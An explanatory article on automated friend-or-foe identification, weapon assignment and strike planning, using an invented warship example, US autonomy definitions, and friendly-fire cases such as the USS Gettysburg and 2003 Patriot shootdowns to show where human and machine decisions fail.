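# Automated friend-or-foe identification, weapon assignment and strike planning: how they work, how they fail, and how much a machine may decide

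## The steps of a strike and the points where a machine can decide

Automated targeting is the use of software for part of the work between detecting an object and attacking it, such as judging whether the object is friendly, choosing a weapon, planning the attack and, in some systems, firing. The Israeli Harpy drone could already find and destroy enemy radar emitters in the early 1990s, and Just Security's July 2026 analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the current US definition. Newer software is used at every stage, so it is useful to ask which stages a given system decides and which it leaves to people.

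Those stages form the strike chain, or kill chain, the sequence of steps from detecting an object to attacking it and assessing the result. The Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US manual on joint targeting, lists six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The department approved a revision in April 2026 but has not published it. The revision probably keeps this sequence, because the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) describes new Air Force targeting doctrine that takes 50 revised definitions from the joint manual and still treats the handling of pop-up targets as a process. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a commercial reference for soldiers, applies the same six steps to defence against drones.

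### One approaching aircraft

Take an invented warship, on patrol during a war between its own country and a neighbour. Airliners still cross the area. The ship's radar picks up an aircraft 90 km away, flying straight at the ship at 300 metres a second. If it holds course, it arrives in

90,000 m ÷ 300 m/s = 300 s.

The captain wants the matter settled before the aircraft comes within 30 km. That leaves 60,000 ÷ 300 = 200 seconds for everything up to the order to fire. (All the numbers are made up.)

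In the find step, the crew uses radar returns, the commander's guidance on what deserves attention and the list of expected flights to decide whether this detection is worth pursuing. Under the Department of Defense manual, the object may be a target already on the planners' list, a new one that needs handling now, or one that can wait for slower planning. If it is not a target, staff discard it or enter it on a no-strike list. If it remains unknown, the sensors keep collecting data. Here the aircraft matches no expected flight, so the crew pursues it. The next step receives a track, which is the system's running record of the object's position, movement and presumed identity, for now "unknown".

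To fix the aircraft, the crew turns more sensors on it and sends an IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge, a radio signal that a friendly transponder answers with a coded reply. This step should produce a location accurate enough for an engagement, an estimate of the time available, and a positive identification, meaning one based on observed characteristics of the object. The aircraft doesn't reply, but that isn't enough to identify it. A little later, a receiver on the ship picks up a type of radar signal that, in this invented war, only the enemy's strike aircraft emit, and the identification officer records the aircraft as an enemy. By then, 120 of the 200 seconds have passed.

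Tracking overlaps with every later step. It starts with an identified target and a plot of its movement, and ends only when the crew knows what the engagement did. It requires decisions about which sensors to keep on the aircraft and whether the object now on the screen is the one the officer identified a minute ago. These decisions are more than clerical, because if two aircraft cross and the software swaps their records, the label "enemy" moves to the wrong one. A crew that loses the track usually has to repeat the fix step, and possibly the find step. If all goes well, tracking gives the next step an unbroken track and an updated estimate of the time left.

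The target step requires most of the judgement. Its inputs are the identified and located aircraft, the available weapons and a list of restrictions. Staff first validate the target by checking that it fits the commander's guidance, that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire), and that no other restriction protects it. Then they choose a weapon, clear the airspace and estimate the harm to bystanders, and someone with the authority approves the engagement. On the ship, this means finding out where the friendly helicopter is and how far behind the enemy aircraft an airliner is flying. The department acknowledges that the step can take a long time because it has so many requirements, but the crew has only 80 seconds.

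In the engage step, an order to carry out the approved option goes to the people firing, who must receive and understand it. The manual adds a second kind of identification here, combat identification, which characterises the object accurately enough to support a decision to engage. It must come before the shot, and it continues during the engagement, so a late IFF reply or a sudden turn away can still change the decision.

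After the shot, the crew assesses the result. The radar return breaks up, which probably means a hit. Under the manual, staff generally do not recommend another attack based on this first assessment, although a commander may authorise one after a confirmed miss. The crew can therefore return to the target step after assessment. If software both judges that the shot missed and fires again, its interpretation of sensor data determines whether force is used.

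A ship carries both sensors and weapons, which shortens the strike sequence. According to the manual, when a single system can detect, identify and engage a target, find and fix are expected to happen almost together, and coordination and approval are expected to take much less time. The shorter sequence also leaves less time for someone to object.

### Who settles a step

Decision authority is the power to decide a step in the strike chain, such as whether to declare a contact hostile or release a weapon. Software may do nearly all the work of identifying a contact without having this authority, if an officer still decides whether the contact is hostile. A simple test of who has it is whether the step goes ahead when the person at the console does nothing.

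A machine can sort information, for example by grouping radar returns into tracks or ranking contacts by distance. It can also make recommendations, for example by proposing that a contact is hostile and that a particular weapon suits it. In both cases, no shot is fired if the operator does nothing. A machine that acts unless stopped announces what it is about to do, waits, and fires if the operator does nothing. A machine that acts alone fires without anyone in a position to stop it.

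Suppose that twelve aircraft approach the ship at once, and that an officer needs 20 seconds to examine each. In 200 seconds the officer can examine only ten. If the software only recommends, the ship holds fire on the other two, which may be about to sink it. If the software fires unless the officer stops it, the ship fires at both, and one may be an airliner. The setting determines whether the ship's crew or the people in the two unexamined aircraft bear the risk, and most of the argument about automatic defence in a mass attack is about who should bear it.

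Sorting deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. A filter that drops slow objects from the display decides the find step for all of them, and nobody at a later step can reconsider. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a US House draft would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. That wording includes software that does not itself fire weapons.

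### The US categories and the "loop"

US policy instead classifies weapons by whether an operator or the machine selects the targets. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets different approval requirements for different kinds of weapon, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target. An operator-supervised autonomous system is designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

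Under the directive, an operator-supervised system is a kind of autonomous weapon because it selects and engages targets without an operator's command. It stays in that category even though an operator can interrupt it, although people often picture it as midway between the other two.

Whether a person or the machine has selected the targets therefore depends on what counts as a selected group. The department's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. A type of aircraft does not qualify. So an officer on the ship who designates "those four aircraft" has selected targets, but one who tells the system to engage "anything of that model coming from the north" has left the selection to the machine. Just Security raises the question of whether a drone swarm sent against a tank formation may hunt the tanks one by one if they have scattered by the time it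 arrives. The directive gives no clear answer, and the same question would arise if the four aircraft split up.

Outside government, most people describe human control of weapons in terms of a loop. A human "in the loop" must approve each engagement, a human "on the loop" watches and can intervene, and a human "out of the loop" can do neither. Just Security's unofficial mapping matches "in" roughly to semi-autonomous systems and "on" to operator-supervised ones, which leaves "out" for unsupervised autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank commentary on the directive's earlier version, pointed out that "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy, and the 2023 text did not add it.

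The loop phrases also fail to describe a whole system, because the answer changes from step to step. The ship's software might work like this:

| Step | What the software does | If the crew does nothing | Human's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Opens a track for every new radar contact | The track opens | Out of the loop |
| Fix | Recommends an identity | The contact stays "unknown" | In the loop |
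| Track | Matches new returns to old tracks, subject to correction | Tracking continues | On the loop |
| Target | Recommends a weapon | No engagement | In the loop |
| Engage | Times and guides the approved shot, subject to an abort order | The shot goes ahead | On the loop |
| Assess | Sorts the sensor data after the shot | No second shot | In the loop |

This is a semi-autonomous system under the US definition, because an officer selected the aircraft. The captain, expecting a mass attack, then switches it to a mode in which the software selects and engages any contact that meets preset criteria while the crew watches. The same hardware is now an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. If smoke then drives the crew from the console, nobody is supervising it, even if it was designed to be supervised.

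The autonomy of real systems likewise depends on settings and orders. Anduril, a US arms maker, markets its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", and they can reportedly carry out a whole mission unaided. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator must still decide whether to engage or abort, so a drone that could work as an autonomous weapon is used as a semi-autonomous one. Because the same drone can run either way, an observer who sees only the strike can't easily tell whether it acted autonomously. After a 2021 UN report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, some analysts concluded that it had attacked autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes.

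Reports on the unpublished 2026 targeting doctrine have the same problem. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg story that the revision opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) quotes the doctrine's reference to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and concludes that a human will no longer always pull the trigger. That may be right, but the quoted words don't establish it, because they also describe software that re-aims a camera at a new contact while a human monitors it. Without knowing which step the words refer to, one can't tell whether they describe a routine convenience or a transfer of the decision to fire.

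There is also a dispute over what counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, argues that software which selects targets and directs other machines against them is itself an autonomous weapon. On the ship, that would include the combat software as well as the missile. This follows well enough from a definition based on function, but the proposal has two versions. The narrower one clarifies existing policy and covers any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The wider one would also cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, including a program that only ranks contacts for an officer, and so would put much of a modern headquarters under rules written for weapons.

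### Three findings about one contact

Whoever holds the authority, the chain has to produce three separate findings about the aircraft, and each needs its own evidence.

"Not known to be friendly" means that the crew has not identified the contact as friendly. This could describe an enemy bomber, an airliner without military equipment, or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. "Hostile" is a positive finding that the contact belongs to the enemy or is carrying out an attack. "Lawful to attack" is a judgement about a particular attack at a particular moment, and it also depends on facts other than the aircraft's identity, such as who else is nearby. A medical aircraft can be protected even when it certainly belongs to the enemy.

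The radio shorthand shared by the US services separates identifying an enemy from having authority to engage it. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025) defines a "bogey" as a contact whose identity is unknown. A "bandit" is a contact positively identified as an enemy under the criteria for that theatre, but the word implies no authority to engage. An older Navy training manual, Navy Flight Manuals' *Multiservice Tactical Brevity Codes*, likewise calls "bandit" "a function of identification". Another code word, "bittersweet", warns that forces may be about to fire on a friend or a neutral.

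The targeting manual assigns the findings to different steps. The fix step produces positive identification, and the target step includes the check against the law of war and the rules of engagement. A single data field in the software can obscure this separation. Suppose the ship's identification program stores only "friend" or "not friend", and the program that chooses weapons treats every "not friend" as a target. Neither program has malfunctioned, but together they have treated an unanswered radio call as proof of hostility and as permission to shoot. The officer who sees the resulting recommendation may be unable to tell that nobody established either one.

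## How friendly forces identify themselves

The approaching aircraft in the ship example did not reply to an IFF challenge. IFF can only confirm friends, so the crew was right to look for other evidence.

British engineers developed the first IFF sets because early radar showed every aircraft as the same blip. In September 1939, British Spitfires shot down two Hurricanes from their own side, an accident that pilots named the Battle of Barking Creek. As a stopgap, the Royal Air Force had its fighters transmit a tone for 14 seconds in every minute, so that ground stations could take bearings and telephone the results to headquarters. The first active IFF set, on trial from 1939, amplified the radar pulse and sent it back, which lengthened the aircraft's blip on the screen. But the set had to be changed each time a radar on a new frequency appeared. A later wartime model, the Mark III, solved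 this by using a question-and-answer signal separate from the radar, and modern systems still work that way.

### One challenge and one reply

Suppose the invented warship is tracking an aircraft 60 km away that is in fact one of its own side's fighters returning home. The interrogator, a transmitter that usually works alongside the radar, sends a short pattern of pulses towards the aircraft. The fighter's transponder receives the pulses, identifies the type of query from their pattern, and transmits a coded reply on a different frequency so that the reply doesn't trigger other aircraft's transponders.

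The ship's equipment then checks whether the reply is one that a friendly transponder should have sent. It also has to work out where the reply came from. The direction of the antenna gives the bearing, and the delay gives the range. Radio waves travel at 300,000 km a second, so the journey out and back takes

120 km ÷ 300,000 km/s = 0.0004 s,

or 400 microseconds, plus a fixed processing time in the transponder, which the receiver subtracts.

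Finally, the software compares that position with the tracks it already has. If one is close enough, the software attaches the reply to it and changes the track's label from "unknown" to "friend". This step can fail even when the exchange itself worked. If a reply is ten seconds old and the fighter flies at 250 metres a second, the reply appears 2.5 km behind the aircraft. The software may find no track there and drop the reply, or find a different aircraft and label that one a friend.

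The word "friend" therefore reaches the screen only if the interrogator transmits, the transponder works, the reply arrives, it passes the check, and the software matches it to the right track. Give each of these an invented reliability of 98 per cent, and assume that they fail independently. The chance that all five succeed is

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90,

so about one challenge in ten to a genuine friend produces no label. Asking again helps if the failures are momentary, since three misses in a row would then happen less than once in a thousand times. It doesn't help if the transponder is broken.

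### What encryption and Mode 5 added

IFF equipment can send several kinds of query, called modes. Civil air traffic control, which adopted a military system in the 1950s, also uses some of them.

| Mode | Users | What the reply carries | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Military | Two-digit mission code | No |
| 2 | Military | Four-digit unit code | No |
| 3/A | Military and civilian | Four-digit code assigned by air traffic control | No |
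| C | Military and civilian | Altitude | No |
| S | Mainly civilian | The aircraft's own address and other data | No |
| 4 | Military | Pulses whose timing depends on an encrypted challenge | Yes |
| 5 | Military | Encrypted data, including position | Yes |

A Mode 3/A reply helps to pick out an airliner, but it is weak evidence of identity. The code has four digits, each from 0 to 7, so all the air traffic in the world shares 8⁴ = 4,096 codes, and a pilot can set any of them in the cockpit.

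A second weakness of the unencrypted modes was that a transponder replied to any properly formed challenge, whoever sent it. During the Second World War, British fighters located German aircraft by triggering their transponders. Mode 4 dealt with this by putting an encrypted number in the challenge. The transponder checks the number against a secret key that changes regularly, and does not reply if the number is wrong. The delay before the reply also depends on the challenge, so an interrogator with the right key can calculate when the reply should arrive.

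In general, the interrogator and transponder hold the same secret key *K*. The interrogator sends a fresh challenge *c*, the transponder computes a reply *r* = *f*(*K*, *c*), and the interrogator does the same calculation and compares the results. Replaying an old reply doesn't work because the challenge has changed. A transponder without the key could only guess. If there were ten possible replies (an invented number), the probability of five correct guesses in a row would be 1 in 100,000. A valid encrypted reply is therefore strong evidence of a friend, provided that the software has attached it to the right track.

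Encryption makes a reply more convincing, but it also adds another reason a friendly aircraft might fail to reply. An aircraft that took off with an expired key fails to answer, just as an enemy would.

Mode 5 uses newer encryption and a more detailed message format modelled on the civilian Mode S. The reply can include the aircraft's own satellite-navigation position, which helps the receiving software match it to a track. Most NATO members began moving to Mode 5 around 2016, but they kept Mode 4 running longer than planned because of the work involved in managing keys and connecting older equipment. The Pentagon's testing office had published the results of a joint trial in 2014 and found deficiencies that required more tests. During such a changeover, a crew has to know which modes each friendly unit can reply to.

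### Position reports over a data link

A ship can also recognise friendly forces without sending them a query, by using Link 16, the network that connects US and allied ships and aircraft. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes it as carrying positions, surveillance data and instructions for coordinating weapons and controlling aircraft. Each participant regularly transmits its identity and its estimate of its own position. The ship's software draws a friendly symbol at that position and, if there is a radar track there too, can combine the two.

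These reports rely on the aircraft's navigation and on the network, whereas IFF relies on the interrogator and the transponder, so one can cover for the other. Suppose that IFF fails to identify a friend 5 per cent of the time and the data link fails 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, both are missing in

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005,

or one case in 200. But both kinds of information end up in the same combat system. If a software fault there hides both in 2 per cent of cases, the combined failure rate can't fall below 2 per cent, four times the figure that the multiplication gave. A crew that counts the two as separate confirmations may be overrating them.

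The link also covers only its members, so it shows nothing for an airliner or for a friendly helicopter without a terminal. If an aircraft drops off the network, its last report soon goes out of date.

### Why silence proves little

A silent contact may also be a light aircraft that carries no transponder, or a friend whose transponder is switched off or loaded with the wrong key. In the Iraq war of 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both its crew. According to New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*, inquiries later found that the Tornado's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly, and that the battery's crew apparently lacked training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the shot.

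A missing reply may also be due to a fault on the ship. Its interrogator may not be transmitting, or the reply may have arrived but never reached the display. In either case, the crew cannot infer anything about the contact from the missing reply. A total failure is fairly easy to notice, because even a helicopter that the crew can see from the deck will stop answering. An intermittent fault is worse because some friends still appear correctly on the screen. The crew then has good reason to think that the equipment works, and treats the next missing reply as a sign that the contact may not be friendly.

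How suspicious a missing reply should seem depends on how often friends, civilians and enemies each stay silent. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former US Air Force fighter pilot described the usual procedure. A pilot on an air defence mission first interrogates the other aircraft and, if no friendly reply comes, flies close enough to identify it by eye. The former pilot added that even an aircraft with its transponder off has given no "basis to engage" unless it shows hostile intent. A ship can't approach an aircraft to identify it by eye, and if the contact is a missile, its crew may have very little time to respond.

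### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy Super Hornet jets over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. The Navy's 152-page investigation report, released with many redactions in December 2025, is unusually good evidence of how friendly identification fails, because the systems described above were all aboard and several were faulty at once.

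The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the strike group made up of the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), citing the investigation, reports that Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack US Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023.

The ship's IFF had been unreliable for weeks. Investigators quoted by TWZ recorded several intermittent faults. Out-of-date replies stayed on the display, Mode 5 replies failed to appear, and replies did not match tracks from the network that ships and aircraft use to pool radar data. Most of these faults occur in the last steps of identification, after a transponder has replied. The crew didn't properly report the faults up the chain of command, and the sailors on watch that night did not know that IFF was not working.

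Link 16 was also in poor condition. It had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days, and that evening it was down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. The ship fired at 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. UTC. If Air Force Times gives all of these times on the same clock, the long outage had ended more than two hours before the shots and doesn't by itself explain them. The investigators did, however, list a fault in the ship's Link 16 position reports among its deficiencies. In Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND research institute, said that with both IFF and the position reports impaired, the ship was not properly tracking the aircraft around it and might misidentify them.

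Radar was less useful than usual. The Gettysburg had reduced its main radar's coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead also had trouble with its radar.

The crew also had little practice working with the people whose aircraft it was protecting. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the accident with the strike group, which it rejoined on 18 December. It took no part in planning the strikes on Yemen that the carrier launched on the 21st. The air wing's briefing on air defence never reached all the units involved, and the air and missile defence commander never fully approved it. One strike group official told investigators that the ships had needed a joint exercise longer than two days, with time to discover what didn't work and try something else.

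The Houthis hit back sooner than the Americans expected. Commanders switched some strike jets to defending the group against drones and missiles, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain enough to call up the chain of command. A US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and had reports of more drones in the air. As the jets came back, some radio messages went unacknowledged. Observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Two that were still flying were labeled "unknown" on the ship's system, and the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

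The faults explain why the jets lacked a friendly label, but not why the crew took them for missiles. The crew was expecting missiles, thought no friendly aircraft were still in the air, and saw contacts heading for the carrier, as jets do when they come in to land. Air Force Times quotes the investigators as also citing an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. If the watchstanders had known that IFF was down, they would have known that the missing replies were not evidence that the contacts were hostile, and they would have had a reason to check by radio.

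The first jet was a tanker coming in to land. Its two crew members watched the missile rise and thought it was aimed at a drone, then saw it turn towards them and ejected before it hit. About a minute later the Gettysburg fired at a second jet, which had just taken fuel from the first. The pilot lit the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind. The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

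Correct information was available elsewhere. At 11:25 the strike group's legal adviser noticed friendly symbols on what the staff thought was an enemy missile, and then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain on the group's staff did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had been launched by 11:26, so only an order within about a minute could have prevented the second shot, which the second jet narrowly escaped. Investigators nonetheless found that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot, and that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the accident.

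The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (as quoted by Task & Purpose; TWZ has "responsible") and wrong given all the information available, and said people at several levels could have prevented it. They said the captain had "low situational awareness" and the watch team was unable to restore it. The Navy had already relieved the captain in January 2025, and it has not published what it did about anyone else. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that the investigators also faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess the accumulated risk in the group.

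U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short account, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the accident to too little integrated training, a crew that didn't speak up forcefully enough and poor cohesion across the group. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. The full investigation cites both the equipment and the people, and is more convincing. Better training might have led the crew to distrust the display, but the display was wrong because of faults the crew did not create.

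The faults extended beyond one ship. A Navy official told reporters that the problem of making IFF work with the rest of the combat system had turned up "across the board". The Navy says it has spent more than $55 million since the accident correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the automated system that manages air defence on its cruisers and destroyers, and has begun 15 training initiatives. The $55 million covers Aegis deficiencies in general, so the cost of the IFF repair alone is unclear. In December 2025, officials said the software work was still under way.

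The captain decided to fire. The automated part of the failure came earlier, in the fix and track steps of the strike chain, when the ship's systems did not give the jets the label that would have protected them.

### Kuwait, March 2026

The next known loss of US fighters to friendly fire in the region came on the third day of the US war with Iran. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the official statement from CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the Middle East, says Kuwaiti air defences "mistakenly shot down" three F-15E jets during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. The jets went down over Kuwait at 11:03 p.m. US Eastern time on 1 March, just after seven the next morning in Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. According to the statement, Kuwait acknowledged the incident and the cause was under investigation.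 No official finding on the cause appears to have followed. Nine months later, an Associated Press report, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026), still attributed the losses only to Kuwaiti air defences.

Most of the further detail comes from unnamed sources. People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter and no longer thought a ground-launched missile was the most likely explanation. It was not clear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. The Wall Street Journal, citing three sources familiar with initial reports, reported that a single Kuwaiti jet had fired three missiles. Rogoway (2026), writing for TWZ, found this account consistent with the visible damage to one of the aircraft but could not confirm it independently.

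A video then appeared that seems to show the fighter and one of the F-15Es close together in a clear sky. Its authenticity is unconfirmed, but Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, thought it was probably genuine. If it is, the Kuwaiti pilot was close enough to identify the aircraft by eye, and a silent transponder could hardly be the whole explanation. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, and that the Kuwaiti pilot might then have seen what he wanted to see, but considered even this barely plausible. An accidental launch might explain one of the three losses, but not all of them.

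Visual identification can still fail. In 1994 two US F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq after their pilots misidentified them by sight, killing 26 people. Janes reports that in June 2026 Iranian pilots gave their own explanation on state television for the F-15s lost over Kuwait. They claimed that they had bombed a US base there in a low-level raid, and that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15s in the confusion. Nothing published by CENTCOM supports this, and the pilots had an obvious interest in making the claim.

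The title of the New Lines Magazine article connects the Kuwait incident to the dangers of AI, but the article acknowledges that the cause may not be known soon. If the press reports are right, a pilot fired at close range. Neither those reports nor CENTCOM's statement attributes any role to AI software.

### The Strait of Hormuz, December 2026

On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, off the coast of Oman, and its pilot ejected safely. Iranian officials said another US aircraft had hit it. The Jerusalem Post's *US military says another American aircraft mistakenly targeted F-16 near Hormuz* notes that Air & Space Forces Magazine had reported, a day before the military spoke publicly, that US investigators suspected friendly fire.

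CENTCOM said in a preliminary assessment on 6 December that the pilot ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", after several Iranian drone and missile threats to merchant ships and US forces. A full investigation is under way. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, writes that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly. An anonymous US official confirmed to Toropin that American forces had fired on the jet, which the official statement does not say explicitly.

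The military has not said whether the F-16's transponder was working, whether the other aircraft interrogated it, what the data link showed, or whether software recommended the shot. For now, anyone who blames AI or rules it out is guessing.

On the same day, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". The new term is less informative about who was hit and could mislead people about the cause. In the Gettysburg case, the trouble began well before anyone chose a target, when the ship's system failed to mark two returning jets as friendly.

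## How sensors and software classify an unknown contact

A contact that sends no friendly reply still reflects radar, gives off heat and moves, and a crew can compare these signs with what it knows about aircraft and missiles. Classification means assigning the contact to a category, such as "fighter", "airliner" or "anti-ship missile". It comes after detection, which only finds where an object may be. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of work on radar pictures taken from aircraft and satellites, treats the two as separate stages, and a system can be good at one and poor at the other.

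### From measurements to a score

The invented warship's radar repeatedly measures a contact's range, bearing and height, and the software calculates speed, course and rate of climb from the changes. The strength of the echo is a rough guide to the object's size, though it varies a good deal with the angle of view. An infrared camera detects heat, so a jet engine stands out against a cold sky unless cloud or haze obscures it. An ordinary camera shows shape and markings if the contact is close and the light is good. Engineers call such measurements "features".

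A rule-based classifier compares a contact's features with written limits. For example, a rule might label a contact "possible missile" if it flies faster than 250 metres a second, is losing height and will pass within 2 km of the ship. Anyone can read that rule and see that a friendly fighter returning to a nearby carrier would also satisfy it.

A learned classifier is trained on a large set of examples that people have already labelled. During training, the program adjusts its internal weights until its answers match as many of those labels as possible. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents a large test set of radar pictures of vehicles, reports that early programs used features that engineers designed by hand, such as the target's geometry, while most current ones learn their own. A learned classifier can pick up patterns that nobody thought to write down, but it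 is hard to find out what those patterns are.

Either kind of classifier can produce a score, say from 0 to 1, for how much a contact resembles an enemy. A score of 0.95 means a 95 per cent probability that the contact is hostile only if the scores matched real frequencies in training and the mix of contacts is still the same. Suppose half of the training examples were hostile, so that 0.95 meant odds of 19 to 1. On a patrol where only one contact in 50 is hostile, the odds before looking at any evidence are 1 to 49. The same evidence raises them to 19 to 49, a probability of about 28 per cent.

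### Where to set the threshold

The threshold is the score above which the software flags a contact as hostile. Suppose that the ship follows 1,000 tracks in the course of a patrol, and that 20 of them are hostile. With invented numbers, one classifier might give these results:

| Threshold | Hostile tracks flagged | Hostile tracks missed | Other tracks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 0 | 98 |
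| 0.5 | 19 | 1 | 29 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

With a higher threshold for classifying a contact as hostile, the system mistakes fewer airliners and friendly forces for enemies but misses more real enemies. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, and only a better classifier or better sensors can reduce both at once.

The right setting depends on what each error costs. Let *M* be the cost of missing an enemy, *F* the cost of a false alarm, and *p* the probability that the contact is hostile. Flagging is worthwhile when

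*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, that is, when *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the crew should flag any contact with a probability of being hostile above 10 per cent. That may be sensible when the flag only turns a camera towards the contact, since a wasted look does almost no harm. When the flag leads to a missile launch, the harm from a false alarm, *F*, may be the deaths of everyone on an airliner, so a threshold that suits the camera is far too low.

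### Twenty enemies among a thousand tracks

With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags 95 per cent of hostile tracks and 3 per cent of the others. Those figures sound good, and a crew might assume that a flagged contact is almost certainly an enemy. But there are 49 times as many other tracks as hostile ones:

20 × 0.95 = 19 true alarms

980 × 0.03 = 29.4 false alarms

19 ÷ (19 + 29.4) ≈ 39 per cent.

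Most flagged contacts are not enemies. The base rate, the share of all contacts that are hostile, matters as much as the classifier's accuracy, and a manufacturer's test report can't supply it.

A missing IFF reply provides further evidence. If 99 per cent of hostile contacts and 10 per cent of the others do not reply, and silence is unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, then about 18.8 of the flagged hostile tracks and 2.9 of the other flagged tracks are also silent. The chance that a flagged, silent contact is hostile therefore rises to about 86 per cent.

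If the ship's interrogator is broken, every contact is silent. Silence then removes none of the false alarms, and the figure stays at 39 per cent. In practice, a crew may not know which case it is in. Suppose there is one chance in five that the interrogator has failed. Silence then occurs for about 99 per cent of hostile contacts and for

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 1 = 28 per cent

of the others, and the answer is about 70 per cent. The crew of the Gettysburg, who wrongly believed that their IFF was working, had no reason to make that correction.

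### Combining sources

Bayes' rule gives the general method for combining evidence. For each piece of evidence, divide how often it appears with hostile contacts by how often it appears with others. The result is its likelihood ratio. If the pieces are independent, multiply the starting odds by each ratio in turn:

(20 ÷ 980) × (0.95 ÷ 0.03) × (0.99 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 6.4.

Odds of 6.4 to 1 are equivalent to the 86 per cent probability found before. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, as when a contact is silent because the interrogator is broken. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds that the contact is hostile.

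The multiplication gives the wrong answer when sources share a fault, as IFF and the data link can. Suppose the ship has two classifiers, one using radar and one using infrared, each with the error rates above, and both flag a contact. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag only 0.09 per cent of the other tracks, and the probability that the contact is hostile is 95 per cent. But suppose something misleads both together in 1 per cent of cases, such as a tracking program that has joined two aircraft into one record. Both will then wrongly flag slightly more than 1 per cent of the other tracks, about ten instead of one, and the probability that the contact is hostile falls to about 64 per cent. The shared fault causes nearly all of the errors the classifiers make together, though it is too rare to show up much in either one's own test results.

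If a ship displays a contact as "hostile" only because another ship sent it that label over the network, its display adds no evidence that the contact is hostile, however many people see it.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence missile batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen. One was the British Tornado with the failed transponder. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, traces the error to a rule-based classifier. The Patriot computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters, were "very broad" because they were meant to cover the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met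 those criteria when it began its descent towards its base in Kuwait.

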